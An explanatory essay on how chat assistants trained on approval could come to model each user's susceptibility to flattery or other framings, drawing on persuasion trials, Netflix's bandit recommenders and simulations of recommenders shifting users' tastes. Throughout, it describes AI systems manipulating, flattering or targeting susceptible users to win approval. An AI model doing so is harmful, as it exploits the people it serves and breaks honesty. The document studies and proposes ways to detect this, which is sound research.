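# How conversational assistants could model user susceptibility, and how to detect and limit it

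## What would count as a susceptibility model

A susceptibility model is a conversational assistant's internal representation of how a particular user's reactions depend on the way it phrases its replies. Beyond representing a user's age, mood or expertise, it would predict, for example, that one person clicks thumbs-up for reassurance and that another prefers blunt criticism. This matters because companies train assistants partly on users' reactions. An assistant with such a model could get more favorable reactions by phrasing things differently for different people, whether or not that helped them.

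### How an assistant is made

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next token well. Pretraining may already push a model towards modelling people, because the next word in a forum post depends on who is writing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites some evidence that language models learn to infer the hidden states of the people who wrote the text, but notes that other researchers contest it.

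OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the response. An approval signal is any user reaction that a developer uses as a reward, such as a thumbs-up, a rating, a reply or a return visit. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward, and it later conceded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

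When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Carroll and colleagues argue that, without other constraints, RLHF probably gives a system an incentive to win approval by any means available, including manipulation. One possible example is the authoritative tone language models often take even when wrong, which may have won raters' approval. But an incentive only means that a behaviour would raise the reward. Too little data, too little training or too small a model can keep a system from finding that behaviour.

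### What it means for a model to represent something

As a model processes a message, each layer turns the text so far into lists of numbers called activations. These are intermediate results in computing the reply, and anyone with access to the model's internals can record or change them.

A user model is what this internal state represents about the person in the conversation. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. Asked for "the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, its answers would have been about Japan. These answers show a revealed belief, which is an assumption about the user that appears in the model's replies to follow-up questions.

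What counts as a susceptibility model depends on what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. In the loosest sense, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter sense requires information that is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could read. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of an object but fails this test, because the brain has to process the signal further before it can easily read the identity. The strictest sense requires that the state affects what the system does. The review doesn't favor one sense, because different senses are useful for different research.

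In 2023, Harding proposed one of the stricter definitions of representation for language models. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes it, activations represent a feature only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information to perform a given task. The paper objects that tying representation to a task makes the notion less general. That loss seems small for susceptibility, because the worry concerns only the task of choosing what to say to a particular user.

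The loosest sense, by contrast, is too easily met to be alarming. Suppose a user writes that she doesn't know what she would do without the assistant. Her words show signs of dependence, and activations computed from them will almost certainly carry those signs too. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, would then detect dependence easily. So a probe's score means little until researchers compare it with the text floor, which is how well the same property can be predicted from the wording alone, without the model.

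### Susceptibility

A framing is a way of putting the same content. An assistant that sees two weaknesses in a user's business plan can set them out candidly, or it can wrap them in praise for the user's courage. It can also put on an expert's authority or appeal to the user's fears. Susceptibility measures how much the choice of framing changes a given user's expected reaction, compared with a neutral version:

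s(u, f) = E[approval | user u, framing f] − E[approval | user u, neutral framing]

Here u is the user, f is the framing and E is the expected value, the average over many such occasions. If approval is a thumbs-up that a user gives or withholds, each expected value is the probability of a thumbs-up. The same subtraction works for behaviour, with "follows the advice" or "comes back tomorrow" in place of approval.

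The figures in this table are invented. They describe two users and two framings of the same content. The candid reply is the neutral version.

| User (invented example) | Approves candid reply | Approves validating reply | Susceptibility to validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent user | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 − 0.50 = +0.35 |
| Independent user | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |

Validation raises the dependent user's chance of approving by 35 percentage points but backfires with the independent user, lowering their chance by 25 points.

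The subtraction removes differences in how easy people are to please. Someone who approves 95 percent of replies however the assistant phrases them has a susceptibility of zero, so a model that captures only a user's high approval rate has not modelled susceptibility. Choosing a different neutral version changes the baseline but not the size of the gap between the two framings for each user. Taking the validating reply as neutral, for example, would give the dependent user a susceptibility to candour of −0.35 and the independent user one of +0.25.

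Research on persuasion uses the word a little differently, because the outcome it studies is a changed belief or action rather than a thumbs-up. A user may enjoy a flattering reply and then ignore its advice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the things that affect how susceptible a person is to persuasion. Because timing matters, u should stand for a person in a particular situation, since a user who usually wants candour may want comfort after a bad week.

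### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose an assistant is talking to the dependent user. Someone who says that it "has a model of her weaknesses" could mean any of the following:

- *The trait claim.* The model represents her traits. It registers that she leans on it for reassurance, which amounts to knowing which row of the table she belongs in.
- *The susceptibility claim.* The model represents how her approval changes with the framing, which amounts to knowing the +0.35.
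- *The use claim.* The model uses its estimate of that change to choose its reply.

A model for which the susceptibility claim holds contains a susceptibility model, whether or not it ever acts on it.

The trait claim can hold without the susceptibility claim. A model could learn to detect signs of dependence in pretraining, because they help predict what a dependent person will write next, without learning which replies that person would approve of. But in the table, dependence and a liking for validation go together, so any state that tracks dependence also carries information, in the loosest sense, about susceptibility. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the visual cortex, where a single cell would, in this loose sense, represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture all at once. A probe trained to predict the approval gain could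 therefore succeed just by detecting dependence.

Comparing users who share a trait but differ in susceptibility can distinguish a model of the trait from a model of susceptibility. Imagine another user who is just as dependent but has told the assistant that she is tired of hearing what she wants to hear, and whose susceptibility to validation is, say, −0.10. Of these two models, only the one that represents susceptibility could predict that the two women will react differently. It might not represent any trait that has an ordinary name, so failing to find a representation of "dependent" or "lonely" users would not show that the assistant lacks a susceptibility model.

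Showing that a model can predict users' susceptibility also doesn't show that it uses those predictions when it answers them. A model that has processed thousands of novels, product reviews and complaint threads may well be able to predict whom flattery pleases. It needs some of that knowledge to help a novelist write a vain character. The same knowledge could have no effect on how it answers the novelist's own questions, in which case everyone would get the candid reply.

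Experiments on other properties show this gap. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarizes 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues as showing that a probe's accuracy is evidence that a property can be extracted from a model's activations, but no evidence either way about whether the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into separate features, removed some of them, and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 percent,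 and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. The contrast was weaker on statements that hadn't been used to select the features, at about 12 percent against 8.5. This probe was for truth rather than a property of users, but it is no safer to infer that a model uses a property of users because a probe can read it.

Testing the use claim therefore requires intervention. One method is steering, which changes the activations along a chosen direction to see how the behaviour changes. Choi and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a user model. The features they extract must match the language model's later behaviour, and changing the features must change that behaviour.

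Behaviour alone can also suggest a susceptibility model where none exists. Targeting means giving susceptible users a different reply from the one other users get. Training on approval could produce it through a simple reflex, "if the user sounds dependent, validate", without the model estimating anyone's approval. The dependent user in the table would be no better off. The woman who is tired of reassurance would reveal the difference, because the reflex would keep reassuring her. This resembles a test that Carroll and colleagues take from earlier work on agency, which checks whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A system that cannot tell its users apart may simply become readier to please all of them, a threshold shift that increases flattery without any user model. The outcome favoured under the table's numbers depends on the mix of users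 and how well the system can distinguish them.

### Welcome personalisation and exploitation

A susceptibility model is not bad in itself. A good doctor has something like one, because she has learned which patients want the survival figures straight away and which need to hear first that there is a treatment. Choi and colleagues observe that accurate user models help an assistant earn reward both legitimately and by gaming the person who gives it. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a personalised behaviour is likely legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

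The rule gives sensible answers in easy cases. A beginner who learns that the assistant left out jargon for his sake will probably be grateful. The dependent user would learn that the assistant played down the weak points of her plan because people who write as she does click thumbs-up more often when it does, and that it described the same weak points plainly to someone else. Few people seem likely to endorse that. If the validation also harms her, for instance by encouraging her to put her savings into the plan, she is what researchers call a gameable user, someone whose positive feedback can be won by harmful means. Her +0.35 alone would not make her gameable.

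El-Sayed and colleagues draw a compatible line based on the method of influence. They think tailoring a message does little harm by itself, and that giving someone with a history of burnout the arguments for taking a break is part of good rational persuasion. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decisions. Personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for example when a system targets an anxious person with fearmongering. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, contains a developer's version of the test. It accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and treats influence that the person would be upset to learn about as a red flag for manipulation.

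The words "fully informed" make some cases harder to judge, because no real user is fully informed. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about how a system works, that its designers may not understand it either, and that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes. To apply the rule, someone has to make a judgement about a hypothetical person on her behalf.

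A deeper problem is that the influence may change the endorsement. After six months of steady validation, the dependent user might sincerely say that she likes things as they are. Her answer is then another approval signal, open to the same framing effects as a thumbs-up. One could instead ask her beforehand, as Carroll and colleagues suggest a platform might ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month. That helps, but platforms have a conflict of interest over some answers, and perhaps should not respect every wish. Asking both before and after does not settle which answer should count when the two disagree.

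Many replies also mix acceptable and unacceptable elements. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The mixture can be even harder to see with an assistant, because the same gentle sentence could be written for an acceptable or an unacceptable reason. The assistant might have softened bad news because that helps the user take it in, or because softened news gets better ratings. The user would probably endorse the softening in the first case and resent it in the second.

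## Estimate how much people differ in what persuades them

An assistant gains nothing from modelling susceptibility if the same framing works best on everyone. The dependent and independent users in the invented table above respond best to different framings. Suppose half of an assistant's users resemble one of them and half the other. An assistant that validates everyone wins approval 65 percent of the time, the average of 0.85 and 0.45. One that is candid with everyone wins it 60 percent of the time. Matching the framing to the user brings 77.5 percent. The gain from tailoring is the 12.5 points by which matching beats the best single framing:

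gain = E[max over f of a(u, f)] − max over f of E[a(u, f)]

Here a(u, f) is the chance that user u approves framing f, and E averages over users.

People can differ in what persuades them without the assistant gaining anything by tailoring its approach to each one. If validation raised one user's approval by 35 points and another's by 5, the assistant could validate both. For tailoring to help, the differences also have to last, or at least follow cues the assistant can see. Otherwise, the assistant can't use a user's past reactions to predict her next one.

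### Persuasion profiles

Researchers were studying such differences well before chatbots became common, and much of their work starts from six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) summarises them by saying that people tend to return favours (reciprocity), value what is rare (scarcity), defer to experts (authority), stick to what they have said they will do (commitment), copy others (consensus) and say yes to people they like (liking). These principles can be used to make any request. A message urging someone to exercise can quote a doctor or mention what the neighbours do, just as an assistant can give the same criticism candidly or gently.

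A persuasion principle that works on average can backfire on many people. Kaptein and van Halteren cite earlier research in which appeals to authority increased compliance overall but could reduce it for up to 35 percent of people. They propose a persuasion profile, a stored estimate of how well each principle works on a particular person. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit profiling, which uses the person's answers to a questionnaire, from implicit profiling, which uses their behaviour.

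To profile someone implicitly, a system must be able to recognise them when they return, make the same request in several ways, and measure whether a request worked. A chat assistant with user accounts and a thumbs-up button can do all three.

### Updating a profile, step by step

Kaptein and van Halteren start each user with an estimate based on other people and adjust it as that user responds:

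estimate = (k + M × μ) / (n + M)

Here n is the number of times the user has received a kind of message, and k is the number of times it worked. The starting estimate, μ, counts for as much as M observations. A large M keeps the user's estimate close to μ until there is a lot of evidence.

In their trial of e-mail reminders, Kaptein and van Halteren set μ at 0.52 for authority and 0.50 for consensus, each with a variance of 0.1. The variance equals μ(1 − μ)/(M + 1), so M is about 1.5. The starting estimate therefore has the same weight as about one and a half reminders, and the user's own responses soon outweigh it. The table applies these settings to an invented user of a fitness service who keeps forgetting to upload her activity data.

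| Reminder | Message sent | Did she upload? | Authority estimate | Consensus estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Authority | No | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Consensus | Yes | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Consensus | No | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Authority | No | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Consensus | Yes | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The first reminder quotes experienced coaches, and she ignores it, so her authority estimate falls to (0 + 1.5 × 0.52)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.31. The second mentions the thousands of people who upload every week, and she uploads, so her consensus estimate rises to (1 + 1.5 × 0.50)/(1 + 1.5) = 0.70.

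The system deliberately uses authority again for the fourth reminder, although consensus has the higher estimate. For each kind of message, it draws a random value from the range that the evidence still allows, then sends the message with the highest draw. An approach that has failed once or twice can therefore be tried again while there is little evidence. After five reminders, the estimates are still uncertain, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

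If her estimate for a neutral reminder is still the trial's starting value of 0.39, her susceptibility is 0.61 − 0.39 = +0.22 to consensus and 0.22 − 0.39 = −0.17 to authority. A persuasion profile is thus a simple susceptibility model, with uploading as the outcome instead of approval, and it doesn't describe her personality.

### The field trials

Kaptein and van Halteren tried the method on 1,129 users of a commercial fitness service. Users received a reminder after three days without uploading, and another after six. A reminder counted as successful if the user uploaded within 24 hours of opening it. The researchers randomly assigned users to four groups. The first received the standard reminder without persuasive text, and the second received authority messages, which had scored best in an earlier questionnaire. The third received a random mix of messages, and the fourth received messages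 chosen by the adaptive profile.

| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, so the evidence for the adaptive profile comes from how success changed over time. Reminders worked less well as users received more of them, and a statistical model estimated a slower decline with the adaptive profile than with the plain reminder (p = 0.017) or authority messages (p = 0.006). The decline was not significantly slower than with the random mix (p = 0.13), and dropout did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.15).

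The random mix is the most informative comparison, because both groups received varied messages but only one received messages chosen for the individual. Variety alone might explain much of the profile's advantage. The profiles may also have had too little data, since users received about nine reminders on average, which gave the system only two or three responses to each of its four kinds of message. The statistical model fitted better when each principle's effect could vary from person to person (p = 0.006), which is some sign of real individual differences.

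Two other tests favoured profiling. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, Kaptein, de Ruyter and colleagues (2012) developed a questionnaire, the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, using responses from 215 people. They then sent 73 people text messages for two weeks to discourage snacking. Messages matched to a person's scores reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched messages did. The comparison with random messages makes this better evidence for matching than the e-mail trial, though 73 people is a small number to divide among several kinds of message.

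The other test was in online shopping. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, found that a system that learned profiles from customers' behaviour brought in more revenue than a non-adaptive version. Variety could explain part of that result too, unless the non-adaptive version varied its messages just as much.

### The trouble with questionnaires

The snacking study relied on people's answers to questions about themselves, and those answers may not measure what they are supposed to. *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* reports a survey of 302 people that included the original scale's questions. Answers about reciprocity, scarcity, commitment and consensus formed distinct clusters, but answers about authority and liking did not. The authority questions included whether people always follow their doctor's advice and whether they always obey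 their superiors. Someone could do one and not the other, and a single "authority" score would then predict little about how they respond to an assistant that sounds like an expert.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger test. Participants answered reasoning questions, received advice from a language model on five of them, and then answered those five again. In three of the four experiments, they also completed a later version of the susceptibility scale. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. In the pooled data from all three, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 3.9-point higher chance of adopting the model's answer.

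One part of the scale, need for cognition (a disposition to think hard about things), predicted about as well by itself as the full scale. People one standard deviation higher on it were 3.9 points less likely to adopt the advisor's answer. It predicted how far people's confidence moved slightly better than the full scale did, at 3.6 points against 3.0. Participants' self-reported expertise in the subject gave no detectable protection.

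Circumstances mattered far more than any of these traits. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, an advisor that had been right every time persuaded 95 percent of them, compared with 61 percent for one that had been wrong every time. That 34-point gap is much larger than the gap of about 8 points between people one standard deviation above and below average on the susceptibility scale.

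Even a strong total score would be of limited use for tailoring, because it estimates how easily someone changes their mind. That could help a persuader decide whom to approach, but not how to phrase the message. Jones and colleagues also found that advisors who flattered the participant in their opening message were more likely to succeed, although the researchers had not assigned flattery at random. If flattery caused their success, an assistant could exploit it by flattering everyone.

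### How much tailoring adds to a good generic message

Language models can write a new message for each reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports studies of this with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts, and 471 participants said which advertisement in each pair they found more effective. For each standard deviation increase in extraversion, preferences shifted 0.29 standard deviations towards the extravert's version. The shift was 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness.

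This shows that people differ in what appeals to them and that a language model can write for some of those differences from a one-line prompt, but not that a tailored advertisement beats a good one written for everybody. Both advertisements in each pair were tailored, so an introvert's preference could come entirely from disliking the one written for extraverts. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale? (2026)* shows why a generic baseline matters, because charity appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

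*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages tailored to the reader with generic ones. Participants read a short message by GPT-4 on one of four political issues, and the researchers measured how far it moved their opinions compared with a control group. Messages tailored to the reader's real demographic and political attributes moved opinion by 4.83 points, messages tailored to false attributes by 3.12, and generic messages by 6.20. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't make its messages more persuasive.

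Teeny and Matz objected that the experiment had used simple demographics where richer psychological traits might have worked. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that better data or future models might make tailoring effective, but noted that political campaigns actually have demographic data and that their own experiment had measured changes of opinion directly. Two explanations remain open: people might respond to political arguments in much the same way, or GPT-4 might model their differences poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce a varied group, such as Democrats, to a single typical view. Learning from each person's reactions could correct that, but it wouldn't help if people respond alike.

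Another widely reported result in favour of tailoring has since weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and other basic facts, the odds that the opponent would agree more with its side afterwards were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts the odds were 22 percent higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from no difference. The paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the facts than without them (p = 0.04), which is the comparison that tests tailoring itself. In September 2026 an *Author Correction* fixed a calculation error and revised the estimated effect of the facts to a 49 percent increase in the odds. The 95 percent interval runs from −3 to +128 percent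 (p = 0.07), so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise estimate. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Personal information made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence, which was the same instruction for everyone, added 2.29 points, about five times the effect of personal information.

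That comparison may understate the value of adapting to people. The models without personal information could still respond to what people wrote in the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the gain from knowing more about someone at the start. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

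Changing political opinions is also a demanding test of tailoring, because a user can approve of a reply without changing her mind. Matz and colleagues collected preference ratings, which are more like a thumbs-up than a change of opinion is. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and found that people judged political advertisements more persuasive when the text matched their openness to experience. Tailoring may well raise approval more than it changes beliefs, but the studies with the strongest generic baselines measured belief.

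### Learning responses without naming traits

Weak results for named traits don't rule out large differences in susceptibility, because a system that records each user's reactions doesn't need to name any trait. After enough replies, the thumbs-ups of the dependent woman who is tired of reassurance would show that she prefers candour.

Smaller differences take more data to detect. About a dozen reactions to each framing would usually be enough to make the dependent user's 35-point gap twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling an effect from chance. For a user who approves about half of all replies and whose gap is 5 points, it would take about 800 reactions to each framing. One person's history can therefore show a strong preference fairly quickly, but it can hardly show a slight one. A system can get by with less data from each user if it also uses data from others who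 have reacted similarly, as recommender systems based on contextual bandits do.

Most research on language models has not tested this kind of learning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* notes that most studies use generic messages in one-off settings, such as rating a single text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues came closer by training a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, giving it personal information, and having it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. The personal information added less than a point, but it consisted of demographics and stated political views, not a record of how the person had responded to different framings before.

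Two experiments from 2026 tested systems that adapted to people during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot received live readings of heart rate and pupil size while it argued against the opinions of 24 participants. People moved towards its view in 53 percent of conversations with the readings and 26 percent without. But the chatbot with readings also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions and was more assertive, a style that might have worked on anyone. A fairer test would compare it with a chatbot that had the same instructions but received another person's readings.

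*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) trained a system that updated its estimate of the user's personality at every turn, and found that this raised its persuasion reward. A language model simulated the users, so the result shows that a system can learn to persuade this way, but not how much real people differ in what persuades them.

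Researchers could test whether learning from reactions adds much by varying the framing of replies at random for several weeks. They would estimate each user's susceptibility from the first half of the reactions and check whether it predicted the second half. If it didn't, even with hundreds of reactions per user, the differences would be too small or too unstable to exploit. If it did, a further trial could compare users whose replies are chosen from their own profile, users whose replies are chosen from a stranger's profile, and users who all get the best single framing. Using a stranger's profile keeps the framings varied but no longer matches them to the user, which would settle the question that the e-mail trial left open. Researchers could conclude that learning adds little if users' own profiles did no better than either alternative in a trial large enough to rule out a worthwhile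 gain.

Researchers would also need to measure how the effect of tailoring varies among users, not just its average. An average gain of 0.4 points could mean that tailoring does almost nothing for anyone, or that it has no effect on 98 percent of users and a 20-point effect on the other 2 percent.

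## Learn from recommender systems that adapt to each user's responses

For years, Netflix has run something close to the trial described above. It presents the same film in different ways, records how each member reacts, and uses this to choose what presentation to show next. Its recommender system, the software that decides what each member sees, is a clear example of how training for engagement produces a model of who responds to which presentation.

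### The same film with a different picture

*Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues, 2017) explains how the company picks the image each viewer sees for a title. Someone who has watched many romances might see *Good Will Hunting* with a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver, while a comedy fan might see Robin Williams. Netflix uses a learning algorithm to find out which signals matter, rather than writing rules such as "show comedians to comedy fans".

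The algorithm is a contextual bandit. It picks an action using what it has recorded about the user (the context), then receives the reward for that action only. At Netflix, the context includes the titles and genres a member has played, their country, language and device, and the time of day. The action is to show one image from a pool of up to a few dozen. The reward is a play, but Netflix also looks at the quality of the viewing, because a misleading image can lead someone to start a title and soon stop watching.

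Suppose Netflix shows two pictures of a film at random, so that 100 comedy fans and 100 romance fans see each picture. The numbers are invented.

| Viewers | Comedian picture | Couple picture |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy fans | 30 of 100 play | 18 of 100 play |
| Romance fans | 12 of 100 play | 20 of 100 play |
| Everyone | 42 of 200 (21%) | 38 of 200 (19%) |

A bandit that ignored the context would end up showing everyone the comedian, and 21 percent of viewers would play the title. A contextual bandit would show comedy fans the comedian and romance fans the couple, and 25 percent would play it. Although the contextual bandit is designed only to maximize plays, its estimates also serve as a model of susceptibility. If the couple is the neutral version, they imply a susceptibility to the comedian of +0.12 for comedy fans and −0.08 for romance fans.

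Like the e-mail reminder system described earlier, the bandit has to keep trying options that currently look worse. The simplest scheme, called epsilon-greedy, might show a random picture 10 percent of the time and the favourite otherwise. Half of the random picks are the favourite, so 5 percent of viewers see the other picture, which lowers the overall play rate by about half a percentage point. Suppose the next comedy fan sees the picture of the comedian and doesn't play the film. The comedian's estimate falls from 30/100 to 30/101. The couple's stays at 18/100, because the system cannot observe what the fan would have done if shown that picture.

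### Testing a new rule on old data

Random showings also let Netflix test a new selection rule before any member sees its choices. The method, called replay, keeps only the logged showings where the random picture matches the one the new rule would have picked, then computes the share of those showings that led to a play.

A rule tends to look too good on the data that produced it, so the test needs a fresh log. If that log has the same counts as the table, replaying the contextual rule keeps the 100 comedy fans who saw the comedian and the 100 romance fans who saw the couple. These 200 viewers played the film 50 times, or 25 percent. Replaying "always show the comedian" also keeps 200 viewers, who played the film 42 times, or 21 percent.

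If exploration shows some pictures more often than others, each matching play has to count in inverse proportion to the probability of that showing:

estimated reward = (1/N) × Σ (reward / probability), summed over the matching showings

Here N counts every showing in the log, matching or not. In the example each picture had a probability of 0.5, so each of the 50 plays counts twice, and the result is 100/400, again 25 percent. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix now reserves a small share of its traffic for random choices and logs the exact probabilities. Replay's weakness is that it discards so much data. With 30 equally likely pictures, only about one showing in 30 would match.

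Chandrashekar and colleagues report that choosing a picture for each member beat showing everyone the best single picture, first in replay and then in a live trial, though they don't give the size of the live effect. The gain was larger for titles the member had not interacted with before. Some pictures were better than others overall, and the personalised choices agreed on average with that overall ranking.

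Kong and colleagues report that a later upgrade raised streaming hours by 0.184 percent over the old system during a month-long rollout, which they extrapolate to about 350 million more hours of viewing a year. The old system was personalised too, so this doesn't measure the value of personalisation itself, but it shows how small an improvement a large platform will pursue. The effects of tailoring in persuasion experiments, which look negligible to a researcher, could matter to a company with a billion users.

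Choosing a film's picture to suit each viewer is not necessarily sinister. A picture of Robin Williams tells a comedy fan something true about *Good Will Hunting*, and she would probably not mind learning why she was shown it. But the film is mostly a drama, so the picture may mislead some comedy fans. Rewarding the system for sustained viewing instead of clicks reduces that problem only if disappointed viewers stop watching.

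### Uplift: who would have acted anyway?

A system that predicts plays can waste its effort on people who would have played the film regardless. Marketers have the same problem with customers, and uplift modelling is their answer. It estimates how much a message changes the chance that a particular person buys:

uplift(u) = P(buys | user u, message) − P(buys | user u, no message)

Uplift modeling uses the susceptibility formula with "no message" as the neutral version. If a message raises one customer's chance of buying from 60 to 62 percent and another's from 10 to 25 percent, a model that predicts purchases would send it to the first customer, and an uplift model would send it to the second. Nobody can observe the same person with and without the message, so the marketer sends it to a random half of customers, learns to predict purchases in each half, and, for each customer, subtracts the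 prediction without the message from the prediction with it.

Kawale and Chow, in *A Multi-Armed Bandit Framework for Recommendations at Netflix*, apply the idea to the billboard, the large banner at the top of the homepage. They ask whether the member would have played the title anyway, perhaps from another row or through search. In their data, the billboard substantially raised one title's low chance of being played, while another title had a higher baseline and less to gain. A policy based on the increase in the chance of a play scored lower in replay than one that maximised plays from the billboard, because it gave the space to lesser-known titles. The choice of reward therefore determined which kind of model Netflix got. Netflix's *MESA*, a system for sending members personalised messages, starts from the same concern that some people would have watched a show without being contacted.

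A marketer needs the subtraction to decide whom to contact, but an assistant that answers everyone can choose a framing without it. Subtracting a user's neutral approval rate lowers the predicted approval of every framing by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Training on approval could therefore teach an assistant to predict how likely each user is to approve of each framing, without separately estimating susceptibility. The dependent user's +0.35 in the earlier table would still be present as the difference between two of these predictions.

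### Changing the user instead of the recommendation

So far the user's tastes have stayed fixed while the system learned them. A recommender could also increase engagement by changing people's tastes to make them easier to satisfy. Three studies examine this possibility, using only simulations.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. This can happen because individual users develop new interests or because some kinds of user leave.

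A common safeguard is to train a system only on immediate reward, so that it gains nothing from influencing its users for later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating costs half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but a learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, because those that had happened to cooperate earlier were receiving the delayed reward when selection took place, so more of them survived.

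The researchers found the same pattern in a toy news recommender, where seeing an article raised a simulated user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60 percent, which suggests that only fairly capable learners learned to shift users' interests. The researchers also tried rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

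The simulation guaranteed some drift, so it is not evidence of how much occurs on real platforms. It does show that selecting among systems can restore an incentive that each system's training left out. The same could happen with assistants if a developer trained every version on single replies and then kept the version whose users came back most often.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define the problem more strictly, excluding accidental changes to users' tastes. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

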